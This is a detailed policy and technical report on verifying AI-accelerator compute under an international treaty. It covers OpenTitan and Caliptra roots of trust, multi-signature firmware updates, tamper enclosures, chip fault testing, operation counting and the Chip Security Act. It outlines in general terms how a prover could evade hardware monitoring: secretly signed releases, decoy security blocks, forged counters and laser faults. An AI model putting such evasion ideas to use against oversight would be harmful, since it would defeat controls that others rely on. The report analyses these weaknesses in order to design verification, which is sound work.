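A reproducible build can show that the agreed release was built from its stated source code, but not that the signers haven't secretly signed another release. In OpenTitan's scheme, the signer can restrict a ROM_EXT release to particular chips by including their identifiers in the signed data. This could be useful for repairs, but it also lets the signer produce a malicious version that runs on a single chip and that nobody else ever receives.

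A public log of signed releases, with entries chained by hashes as in Git, makes this harder to hide. A verifier rejects any report whose firmware hash is not in the log, and the chips can refuse to install a release without proof that it is logged. The log's operator could still show each party a different list, so the parties should keep their own copies and regularly compare the latest hash. A secret release could still go undetected on a chip that nobody checks and whose software does not require proof of logging. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves that somebody signed an update, but proving that a party did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key.

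### Ownership transfer and why a treaty needs the opposite

One of the guarantees OpenTitan aims to provide is that owners can install their own keys while the Silicon Creator vouches for the hardware. A company that buys a used server can thus take control of its security chip without trusting the previous owner. In the draft protocol published by OpenTitan, a transfer to a named buyer works as follows:

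1. The seller sends the chip an unlock command that contains the buyer's public key and a random number stored in the chip, and signs it with a key reserved for this purpose.
2. The buyer writes its own keys and settings into a spare page of the flash memory and its firmware into the spare half.
3. The chip restarts and tries to run the new firmware. If it finds no valid copy, it starts the old firmware.
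4. The buyer sends a signed activation command, and the chip locks itself to its new owner.

The random number changes after each successful command, so nobody can replay an old command. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip also generates a new owner secret, which gives it a new owner identity in later attestation reports.

Under a treaty, the prover owns the accelerators. If it also controlled the verification chip in this way, it could install firmware that counts only every second operation. A verifier that asked for attestation would see an unfamiliar hash, so this might be acceptable under a treaty that only requires recording and checking. Requiring the chip to block operations would be pointless, because the prover could install firmware that never blocks anything. If the verifier owned the chip instead, it could install firmware that spied on the prover or shut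 down its data centre. The treaty therefore needs a rule that neither party can remove alone.

OpenTitan already has some of the features needed for joint ownership. A manufacturer can disable ownership transfer and assign the chip to a fixed owner. The draft protocol also has a mode that lets only the existing owner change the settings, and only to a newer version. The draft suggests that an owner might keep its most important key in an offline hardware security module that several people have to unlock together. The two states could set up a joint body as the fixed owner and protect its key this way.

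However, the chip would receive only one valid signature and could not verify how many parties had agreed to it. The parties would have to trust the hardware security module to enforce the vote. The Silicon Creator could also sign a new ROM_EXT that did not enforce the ownership rules, so the joint body would have to take over the Creator's role as well. OpenTitan's key scheme allows an owner to act as its own Creator. The safest solution would be ROM code that requires signatures from several parties, but the parties would have to agree on that code before tape-out.

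### Updates that need several signatures

In the flexHEG proposal, the chip itself checks that enough parties have approved a firmware update. Its guarantee processor stores the public keys of n signers and installs an update only if at least k of them have signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the processor computes the hash of the new firmware and checks the attached signatures one at a time until it has found k valid ones. It skips signers who are not on its list and signers whose signature it has already accepted, so that one party can't submit its own signature k times. A complete version would also have to check version numbers, since old firmware with a known flaw still has k valid signatures.

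Suppose there are five signers, two from each of two rival blocs and one neutral.

| Signatures required (k) | Can one bloc pass an update alone? | Can a bloc and the neutral pass one? | Refusals needed to block | Can one bloc block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 4 | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | 3 | No |
| 4 | No | No | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | 1 | Yes, and so can the neutral |

If an update requires four signatures (k = 4), it needs at least one signer from each bloc, because one bloc and the neutral signer have only three signatures between them. But this also lets either bloc block a security patch, and a bloc that was secretly exploiting a flaw in the chips would have a strong reason to block the fix.

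With k = 3, neither bloc can stop a patch alone, but one bloc and the neutral party can impose new rules on the other bloc. They could also remove that bloc from the list of signers, because an update can change who approves later updates. The neutral party would come under intense pressure, and a bloc that stole the neutral party's key would no longer need its consent.

If an update needs signatures from k of n signers, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, but with five signers and k = 4, one refusal still leaves the four signatures needed to approve the update.

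Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to update the whole system, while letting a smaller majority change settings within a fixed range. The smaller majority could then adjust a reporting limit, for example, but could not repair faulty code. This is safer than requiring four signatures for new rules and only three for security patches. Both are new code and the chip cannot distinguish them, so a bloc and the neutral could label any change a patch.

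Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto, since a coalition could otherwise write rules that slow down the type of chip one of them uses. For two rival blocs, k = 4 is therefore more realistic than k = 3. With k = 4, however, new restrictions pass only if the party least worried about AI agrees to them.

### When the signers disagree

If the treaty only requires recording and checking, the prover can decide when to install an update, because attestation shows which version its chips are running. A treaty that requires blocking has to force updates by stopping accelerators whose firmware or licence has expired. Petrie and Aarne point out that the operator can deliver licences without connecting the chip to the internet. But the chip needs a reliable clock, because if it only counted its own operating cycles, the operator could leave it idle and save up permitted time.

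With k = 4 and an expiry date, either bloc could shut down all the accelerators by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer signers extend the life of the existing firmware. In the example with five signers, if an extension took only two signatures, a bloc could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old firmware for a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension took four, either bloc could still force a shutdown. Three is the best compromise, although a bloc and the neutral signer could still arrange a secret extension.

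Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that a signer cannot approve two conflicting versions unnoticed. They also consider a fallback in which chips with expired firmware follow a stricter set of rules that always permits small computations, so that a refusal to sign would do less damage. But the fallback would be technically difficult, and if someone found a flaw in its rules, the signers could not repair it without the chip owners' cooperation.

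### Seals, sensors and physical keys

These signatures don't help if the prover can open the chip and read its keys. Aarne and Petrie propose sending devices between facilities in tamper-evident packaging and assigning them to customers at random, so a saboteur could not direct an altered batch to a particular data centre. After installation, they would use cameras and random inspections, and have each device log when it was switched off. The prover would have to explain any gaps in the log, because an attacker might turn off the power before opening the enclosure.

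Inspectors should also investigate chips that fail. OpenTitan's life cycle includes a SCRAP state, which permanently disables the chip and does not require the owner's consent. A prover could use it to destroy an incriminating record and then report an ordinary defect. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction. The verifier should be able to examine them first and should keep signed copies of the logs elsewhere.

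A tamper-evident enclosure can be fairly simple. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as those in the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. The device measures the mesh each time it needs the key. If someone drills through the wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer reproduce the key, so it can't sign reports or decrypt its data. This design needs no battery, and scanning the idle device reveals no stored key.

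Reproducing a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and a probe could read the key while the chip is using it. A PUF is also a weak way to block use of an accelerator after tampering. Designers could encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs, so that damage to the enclosure makes the accelerator unusable. But if an employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy of the firmware, it could unlock every device.

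A tamper-responsive enclosure uses powered sensors that can react within milliseconds. They may monitor the mesh, radio reflections inside the enclosure, radiation, laser light, or sudden changes in voltage and temperature. A battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power. The enclosure could disable the accelerator by discharging large capacitors into it, which would also work with existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne also mention an experimental method that would burn the chip with nanothermite, which reacts very quickly and produces intense heat.

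The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200, and openings for air or coolant could admit a probe. One solution is to pass the air through metal foam, which blocks any straight path, and have the sensors monitor the foam's shape by radio.

A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment but more likely to need opening for repairs. If 5 per cent of accelerators need repairs each year, an enclosure holding eight has about a 34 per cent chance of needing a repair within a year, and one holding 72, as in some of Nvidia's racks, has about a 98 per cent chance. The operator could include spares and leave broken accelerators inside, but an attacker who got into a larger enclosure would still have access to every accelerator in it.

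### What a FIPS 140-3 level means

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that protect keys. It has four levels, and the table summarises their main physical requirements.

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
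| 4 | An envelope that detects intrusion from any side and erases secrets, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 2 corresponds roughly to a tamper-evident enclosure and level 4 to a tamper-responsive one. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The two companies publish little about their protections, so outsiders have difficulty assessing the devices.

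A level 4 certificate would not be enough for a treaty. It covers the erasure of secrets, but an accelerator may work without any secrets, so blocking also requires the enclosure to disable the accelerator itself. A rival state might also distrust a certificate issued under an American programme. The parties could still use the standard as a list of minimum tests and have their own laboratories run them.

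### Fraunhofer's tests of OpenTitan chips

An attacker who gets through the enclosure still has to defeat the chip. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests of OpenTitan's resistance to such attacks, using both engineering samples and production chips. The testers assumed a very strong attacker with physical access and opened the packages with chemicals and precision milling to expose the silicon.

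The testers examined the Ibex processor, the memory, the encryption circuits and the circuit that does the large-number arithmetic for signatures. In side-channel attacks, they tried to work out secret keys from measurements of the running chip. In fault attacks, they used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to disturb the program. A well-timed fault can make a poorly protected device skip a signature check and start unauthorised firmware. They also recorded the faint light that working transistors give off, which helped them find the security-critical parts of the chip.

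Fraunhofer AISEC reports that the work led to several hardening measures and better testing tools, which will benefit future tape-outs. Its public accounts describe security vulnerabilities only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which attacks succeeded, how much effort they took, or whether the chips already in Chromebooks have weaknesses that only new silicon can fix. The institute also says its laboratory site holds a certificate at EAL 7, the highest level of the international Common Criteria standard, but that certificate is not a rating of the chip.

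This is better evidence than a source code review, because power consumption and the response to laser faults depend on the physical chip. But the institute worked closely with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and has since joined the project as its security testing partner, so a suspicious state would want to repeat the work. OpenTitan makes this easier by publishing its catalogue of side-channel and fault tests. Treaty parties should run these tests on engineering samples before ordering the full delivery.

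## Connecting an open chip to a proprietary AI accelerator

An open root-of-trust chip can report accurately only on the data it receives from the closed accelerator around it, even if the chip's design is sound, its silicon has been inspected and its keys are well guarded. If the accelerator performs 2,000 operations but reports 1,000 to the chip, the chip will put a valid signature on the wrong number.

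Baker and colleagues warn that the open chip may also be a decoy with no control over the accelerator. A dishonest manufacturer could include the published block unchanged but have the accelerator start from different firmware in another memory. The block would still match the agreed layout under a microscope and send correct attestation reports. Inspectors could test for this by giving a sample accelerator firmware with an invalid signature. If the accelerator starts anyway, the block does not control start-up. If it doesn't start, the block controls at least one way of starting it, but inspectors would still have to trace the wires to the accelerator's reset circuits and firmware storage to rule out ways that bypass the block.

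### Four places for the open chip

| Placement | What the chip can observe | What the verifier still has to trust | Can existing machines be fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block inside the accelerator | Instructions, memory and internal state, if the designer connects them | The proprietary circuits that supply these signals | No |
| Network card on the data path | Traffic between servers, and accelerator memory on request | That no traffic takes another route and that the memory readings are genuine | Yes, with the operator's help |
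| Server management module | Power use, and possibly accelerator memory | The components that supply the readings | Yes, if the server takes plug-in modules |
| External power or network sensors | Electricity use, or a sample of the traffic | The method of working out what the accelerator did from the readings | Yes |

A block inside the accelerator could have the best access, but only the accelerator's designer can add it, and only to new products. The designer could reduce the risk of a decoy by making the accelerator depend on the block. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some logic that the accelerator needs and has a computing allowance that shrinks with use. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. A prover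 would have to defeat thousands of blocks to remove the limits on one accelerator. But the accelerator's designer could still connect the blocks wrongly, and auditors would have thousands of connections to check. The blocks would also be exposed, with no single protective boundary around them.

In flexHEG, an interlock is a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising way for outsiders to build one is to modify or replace the network card, which connects an accelerator to other servers. Amazon already puts its own network cards in racks of Nvidia accelerators. In the flexHEG version, each card would create a key to encrypt its outgoing data and send that key only to approved cards. The cards would therefore have a reliable list of the accelerators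 working together. But large cloud companies have their own systems for encrypting and managing this traffic, and replacing them would be costly.

Network cards used as interlocks would miss much of the traffic inside a rack. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over separate NVLink connections that do not pass through the network cards. On an H100, NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the connection that leads to the wider network.

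This gap matters less for a limit on very large training runs. At the H100's top speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, a rack of 72 accelerators would need about five and a half years to perform 10^25 operations. Even a rack four times as fast would need more than a year. A developer who wants to finish sooner has to use many racks, and the traffic between them has to pass through the cards. Smaller jobs, such as modifying a finished model, could stay within one rack.

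The card can also request data directly from the accelerator's memory, but the reply passes through several components, and a sophisticated attacker might forge it. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps might be able to check the memory by filling it with random data and then asking for the data back. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at 100 gigabytes a second each transfer would take less than a second. An accelerator that returned all the data would have had no room for a hidden model at that moment, but the prover could have moved the model elsewhere in the server beforehand.

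A server management module is a small computer that monitors a server and controls its power. The DC-SCM standard puts it on a plug-in card, so the operator can replace it without replacing the main circuit board. The NVL72 is mostly compatible with this standard. The module could be useful for checking firmware. MacDonald and colleagues describe OpenPRoT, open-source firmware for a root of trust that checks the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. The module is less suitable for monitoring AI work, because it is not on the main data path and because Petrie and Aarne expect its readings to be easier to forge.

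External sensors require the least trust in the accelerator. An accelerator can send a false operation count, but it can lower the reading on a power meter only by using less power. An existing flexHEG prototype uses detailed power measurements, though it is harder to work out from such readings what the accelerator did. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using power, network and processor data. These tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against developers who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

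A prover could explain suspicious power use by claiming that it ran a permitted job twice when it ran it only once. To catch this, Baker and colleagues propose checking declarations for near-duplicates. With network taps, a verifier can learn little from encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the keys. For existing accelerators, a network card combined with an independent power meter is probably the best choice, since a prover would have to make two very different kinds of evidence agree.

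### Caliptra, an open block for data-centre chips

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for use inside data-centre chips, including GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust in their own chips and their suppliers' chips, and AMD sought a common design. The three companies announced Caliptra in 2022 at the Open Compute Project, an organisation where companies share data-centre hardware designs. Nvidia joined soon afterwards. CHIPS Alliance (2022), the Linux Foundation group that took in the project that December, lists Nvidia among the four founders. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Google's Partha Ranganathan said that the community could harden a block that everyone could trust across many kinds of chip.

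CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* lists the block's functions as identity, measured boot (recording the hash of each program before running it) and attestation. Caliptra first runs unchangeable ROM code, then a short program called the First Mutable Code, and finally the Runtime, which answers requests from the rest of the chip. As in OpenTitan, changing the firmware changes the keys.

None of these functions counts operations or recognises a training run. Caliptra can prove that an accelerator started with firmware that contains a counter, but to know what the counter measures, the verifier has to read that firmware, which may be proprietary. Caliptra's own firmware has to be open source, and SemiAnalysis reports that the project forbids proprietary versions signed by a chip's manufacturer. This rule does not cover the rest of the accelerator's firmware.

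How much Caliptra controls depends on how the chip's designer builds it in. SemiAnalysis describes two arrangements. In the older one, the larger chip's own ROM code controls what loads and when, so the verifier has to trust the ROM code to run the same firmware that Caliptra measures. In the newer one, Caliptra controls firmware loading and the signals that release other parts of the chip from reset. A treaty should require the newer arrangement, and inspectors should check that the reset signals reach the accelerator's processors.

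An engineer on the project told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra takes up well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre process, so the block itself is small enough to inspect realistically. Tracing its connections through the proprietary chip will likely take more work.

CHIPS Alliance (2024) released the first version of the specification in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025. Version 2.0 can come with a larger subsystem that includes a Manufacturer Control Unit. This unit can recover the chip from damaged firmware and receive updates for its other parts, so an auditor has more code to read. Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to withstand quantum computers. Microsoft says the new subsystem also supports ownership transfer, which would raise the question, as in OpenTitan, of who may replace the firmware.

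A verifier needs to know the exact version of Caliptra in each accelerator. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* tells designers not to use the version 2.0 circuit design from releases before 2.0.2, because of ROM compatibility requirements. lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have since worked on more thorough tests for version 2.2 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

Anyone may read, use and contribute to Caliptra, but the four founding companies control its direction. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that these companies make up the technical committee, which decides major issues by a three-quarters vote. Any three of these American companies can therefore change the design without the fourth, and no Chinese company has a vote. The parties to a treaty could choose one published version and approve any later changes themselves.

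It is unclear which AI accelerators on sale in 2026 contain Caliptra, if any. Microsoft and Google originally aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, and engineers told SemiAnalysis that the two companies would also require it from suppliers. Microsoft now reports "broad adoption", and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says cloud providers increasingly embed it. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into its TCU, but that is a security chip for servers, not an accelerator. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but this does not show that its GPUs contain it. A verifier should ask for the Caliptra version number and integration documents for a particular accelerator model, then confirm the answers on samples.

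### Nvidia's own security features

Nvidia's GPUs already contain processors with the access that an open chip would need. According to Petrie and Aarne, each GPU reportedly has between 10 and 40 small cores based on RISC-V. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the software on the server's main processor. The GPU System Processor has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, and Nvidia could in principle add monitoring functions to it through a firmware update, without new hardware.

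Outsiders cannot properly audit Nvidia's GPU System Processor. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, so anyone may build a processor that runs the same instructions, but Nvidia's design is proprietary. The security logic appears to be formally verified, which is a good sign, but a rival state would need to see both the proof and the design. Baker and colleagues also point out that the GPU System Processor has broader duties, whereas the security experts they interviewed often favoured a separate part of the chip used only for security.

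| | Caliptra | Nvidia's GPU System Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Public | Proprietary |
| Main purpose | Identity, measured boot and attestation | General management of the GPU, including security |
| Access to the AI work | Only what the accelerator's designer provides | Full access to the GPU |
| Main question for a verifier | Is it properly connected? | What does it actually do? |

Nvidia's version of confidential computing combines the GPU with a protected environment on the server's main processor, and the H100 can encrypt the traffic between the two. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are trying to use this to produce evidence about training. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that the machine initially loads. A temporary key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

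Such records can show that a developer ran a declared job, but the developer can also run other work on the same machine without recording it. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each record include the number of GPU-hours used. If a developer has 1,000 GPUs running for 100 hours and its records account for only 70,000 GPU-hours, it has to explain the other 30,000.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing was an early-access version that worked only within a single server and did not support Nvidia's own Grace processors. Nvidia did not claim that the feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Recent physical attacks on protected environments of this kind imply that a signed report deserves less trust when the party being checked has the machine in its own building.

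Confidential computing can also interfere with an open verification chip. Nvidia's implementation blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which protects the developer's data but would stop the network card from checking that data. Nvidia would have to create an exception for the verification chip, and both parties would need to confirm that no other device could use the exception.

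These features are already useful where the parties trust Nvidia. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run AI safety evaluations without exposing confidential information. A national regulator could build on this pilot. Under a treaty between rivals, Nvidia's reports could be additional evidence, but the verifier would need another source to compare them with.

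### Counting operations across accelerators

With the flexHEG method of counting operations, an open chip can produce some figures itself but has to take others from the accelerator. Each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that may have contributed to its data. Before a job begins, the operator turns the accelerators off long enough to erase their memory. Each chip then gives its accelerator a new identity and starts its count at zero. The table compares this log with a simple running total.

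| Event | Running total | Log with one entry per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | B has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000; total 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000; total 3,000 |
| A performs another 500 and sends the result to B | B has 3,000 + 5,500 = 8,500 | B's log: A 2,500, B 1,000; total 3,500 |

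The error in the running total grows with every exchange. A chip can safely keep the higher of two log entries because an accelerator's own count never falls during a job. The higher entry is therefore always the later one and includes the lower.

Accelerators often start sending a result before they have finished it. The log travels ahead of the data, so it would omit any operations performed during the transmission. Petrie and Aarne therefore add an allowance for these operations. If A has performed 2,000 operations and is expected to perform up to 100 more while sending, its entry is 2,100, and the chip stops the transmission if A exceeds that number. The allowances do not accumulate, because later entries replace earlier ones. But a sensor that only monitors the traffic cannot stop a transmission or attach a log to it. Under a treaty limited to recording and checking, the chips could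 exchange logs over a separate cable and report any operations beyond the allowance.

The method also leaves out work that never reaches another accelerator. Suppose a third accelerator, C, performs 5,000 operations in failed attempts to generate training examples and sends nothing. C will not appear in the log of the finished model. The treaty would have to specify whether such work counts towards the limit.

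The open chips supply the identities in the table, the record of who sent data to whom, and the sums. The numbers 2,000, 1,000 and 500 describe work inside the accelerators. If A's counter showed only half its operations, the log after the third event would contain 1,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 2,000 instead of 3,000, even though every signature was valid and every sum correct. If A and B were also connected by a link that the chips could not observe, B's work might be missing from A's log altogether.

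Petrie and Aarne assume that the chip can obtain the local count and suggest three sources for it:

- The accelerator's performance counters are the easiest to use. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest prover, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.
- The chip can calculate the count from the programs sent to the accelerator. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, for example, takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. This does not require a counter, but the chip has to receive every program, and the accelerator has to execute it as documented. A network card may not receive the programs, because the server's main processor can send them to the accelerator by another route.
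- Power use gives an independent but approximate figure. It can expose a large discrepancy but not a small one.

Baker and colleagues propose testing the second source by re-running a random sample of programs on trusted hardware. This would show whether the accelerator's instructions do what the verifier thinks they do. The flexHEG chip's own random re-checks would serve a similar purpose.

The verifier can also set an upper limit on the count without using the accelerator's counters. It assumes that every accelerator ran at top speed for as long as it was switched on. For 10,000 H100s over 30 days, this gives

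10,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

At 40 per cent utilisation, the true figure would be about 2.1 × 10^25. The verifier needs to know the accelerator's real top speed, which inspectors can calculate from its arithmetic circuits and clock speed. The verifier must also check that the operator has not raised the clock speed since the inspection.

If the treaty's limit is 10^26 operations, the upper bound alone shows that the developer has complied, even if all its counters give false readings. If the limit is 3 × 10^25, the developer may have complied but has to prove it. The verifier should then accept the lower figure only if the program records, the random re-checks and the power readings support it.

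## Cost, time and political acceptance

An open verification chip would be cheap to develop compared with the accelerators it would monitor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a development programme run independently of the accelerator manufacturers would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that an open processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the block would cost $3 million to $12 million. Most of the other work is on the enclosure and the software that describes and checks AI workloads.

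The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and industry would then turn the open specifications into a product. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the figure is not an independent check on the flexHEG estimate. The money could go to several competing teams or to a single research organisation, and the single organisation would probably be faster. A treaty might benefit more from competing teams, because they would produce the separate designs that voting between chips requires.

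Installing the chips would cost far more than designing them. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with high-level political backing. On a $30,000 H100, that is $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. Even the lowest range would total $1.2–2.4 billion for four million H100s. A simple security chip would cost well under $300 per H100, since the Baochip-1x board sells for about $9. A guarantee processor with its own tamper-protected enclosure might cost more than $300, especially if technicians have to take servers offline to install it.

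### The 2027 deadline

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and the most advanced AI might still run on that hardware years later. The flexHEG report's estimate rules out meeting this date with a processor built into the accelerator. The report allows one to four years to add the processor to all leading accelerator designs. Older accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, according to an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025, when the report appeared, would have finished in late 2028 at the earliest. One that starts in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

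The second part of the estimate assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, older accelerators will make up a larger share of total computing power for longer. Older accelerators would also remain a problem for a treaty with a low limit, because 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in about five months.

Retrofitting a separate device avoids the wait for new accelerators, but someone still has to develop the device. The table compares the plans with two existing open security chips.

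| Project | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HEP | About 1.5 years to working chips | A modest chip without permanent memory or a trustworthy noise source |
| OpenTitan | About seven years from first work to production | A commercial root of trust, too slow to monitor an accelerator |
| IFP's proposal | Three years | A prototype for industry to develop further |
| Integrated flexHEG | 3.7–7.9 years after a manufacturer starts | Accelerators with built-in verification replace older ones in advanced AI development |

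Even if engineers finished a layout in December 2026, a foundry with IHP's turnaround of six to eight months would deliver the first chips between June and August 2027. The engineers would then have to test them and perhaps correct the design before ordering a large batch. Large-scale use of a new open chip in 2027 therefore looks unrealistic. Firmware and software changes could be ready sooner, but they rely on the security of the proprietary accelerator.

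Some preliminary work exists. ARIA, the British government's research agency for ambitious technology, commissioned the flexHEG reports, which mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, points to working prototypes of location checks on H100s. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is much further along and already in wide use. But none of these is an open guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. The power meter comes closest to the purpose of a verification chip, because it measures what an accelerator is doing, while the other tools mainly report where it is or whether it is working properly.

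### What the Chip Security Act would require

Governments have so far shown more interest in where accelerators are than in what they compute. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Its supporters present it as a way to enforce existing export controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said China was trying to get around those controls. The committee also cited criminal charges against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

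The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In early December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but at that point it had not passed this one or released the final text. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the act had changed very little.

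Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the law proposed for the defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The term includes regular inspections of a customer's site, statements by a reliable company that it can account for all the chips, and location checks using signals sent to a trusted server. Inspections and company statements could therefore qualify without any technical checks.

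If the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026 with these deadlines, the department will have to report on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and apply them by the end of the year. It would assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could take two more years to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also wants random or short-notice inspections, because a customer that knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. This objection to scheduled inspections also applies to a treaty.

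The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, or about $12 million by 2031. It also estimates that the bill's requirements for private businesses would cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only the cost of supplying information to the department. The figure excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves, including what chipmakers would spend on changing their products, because the rules for such estimates do not count the conditions of an export licence as a requirement imposed on business.

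Huizenga's version would not oblige chipmakers to publish their designs or let customers inspect them. It would not apply to chips in the United States either, so it could not by itself support a mutual limit. Rehman points out that one optional provision could help with a later treaty. It would let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, which would help inspectors look for accelerators that a state had failed to declare.

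### Backdoors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoor risks and provide evidence.

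Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that such functions should not exist. He wrote that a built-in shutdown function would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

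The American sponsors want different things. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying, ahead of a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted both tracking and rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

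The Chip Security Act avoids this. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the American think tank CSIS, noted that an early draft would have prohibited features that disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's version is weaker. It states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would restrict where a chip can work. This does not forbid the department from requiring either one under other powers, which a suspicious foreign buyer would notice.

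The Institute for Progress wants independent experts to be able to confirm that open verification hardware has no backdoors, and thinks this would let the United States export AI chips more widely. But its proposed enclosure would make the chip unusable after tampering, and the hardware's processor could also stop training runs above a threshold unless the developer had a licence. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies to both functions, even if the whole design is public.

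### What openness can settle

The Chinese regulator's complaint was about hidden functions. Nvidia can deny that the H20 has a backdoor, but its customers cannot check because the chip is closed. Publishing the design of a verification chip and letting both parties inspect samples would provide evidence about that chip. This would answer only part of the complaint, because outsiders would still know little about the accelerator next to it, which could also contain a backdoor.

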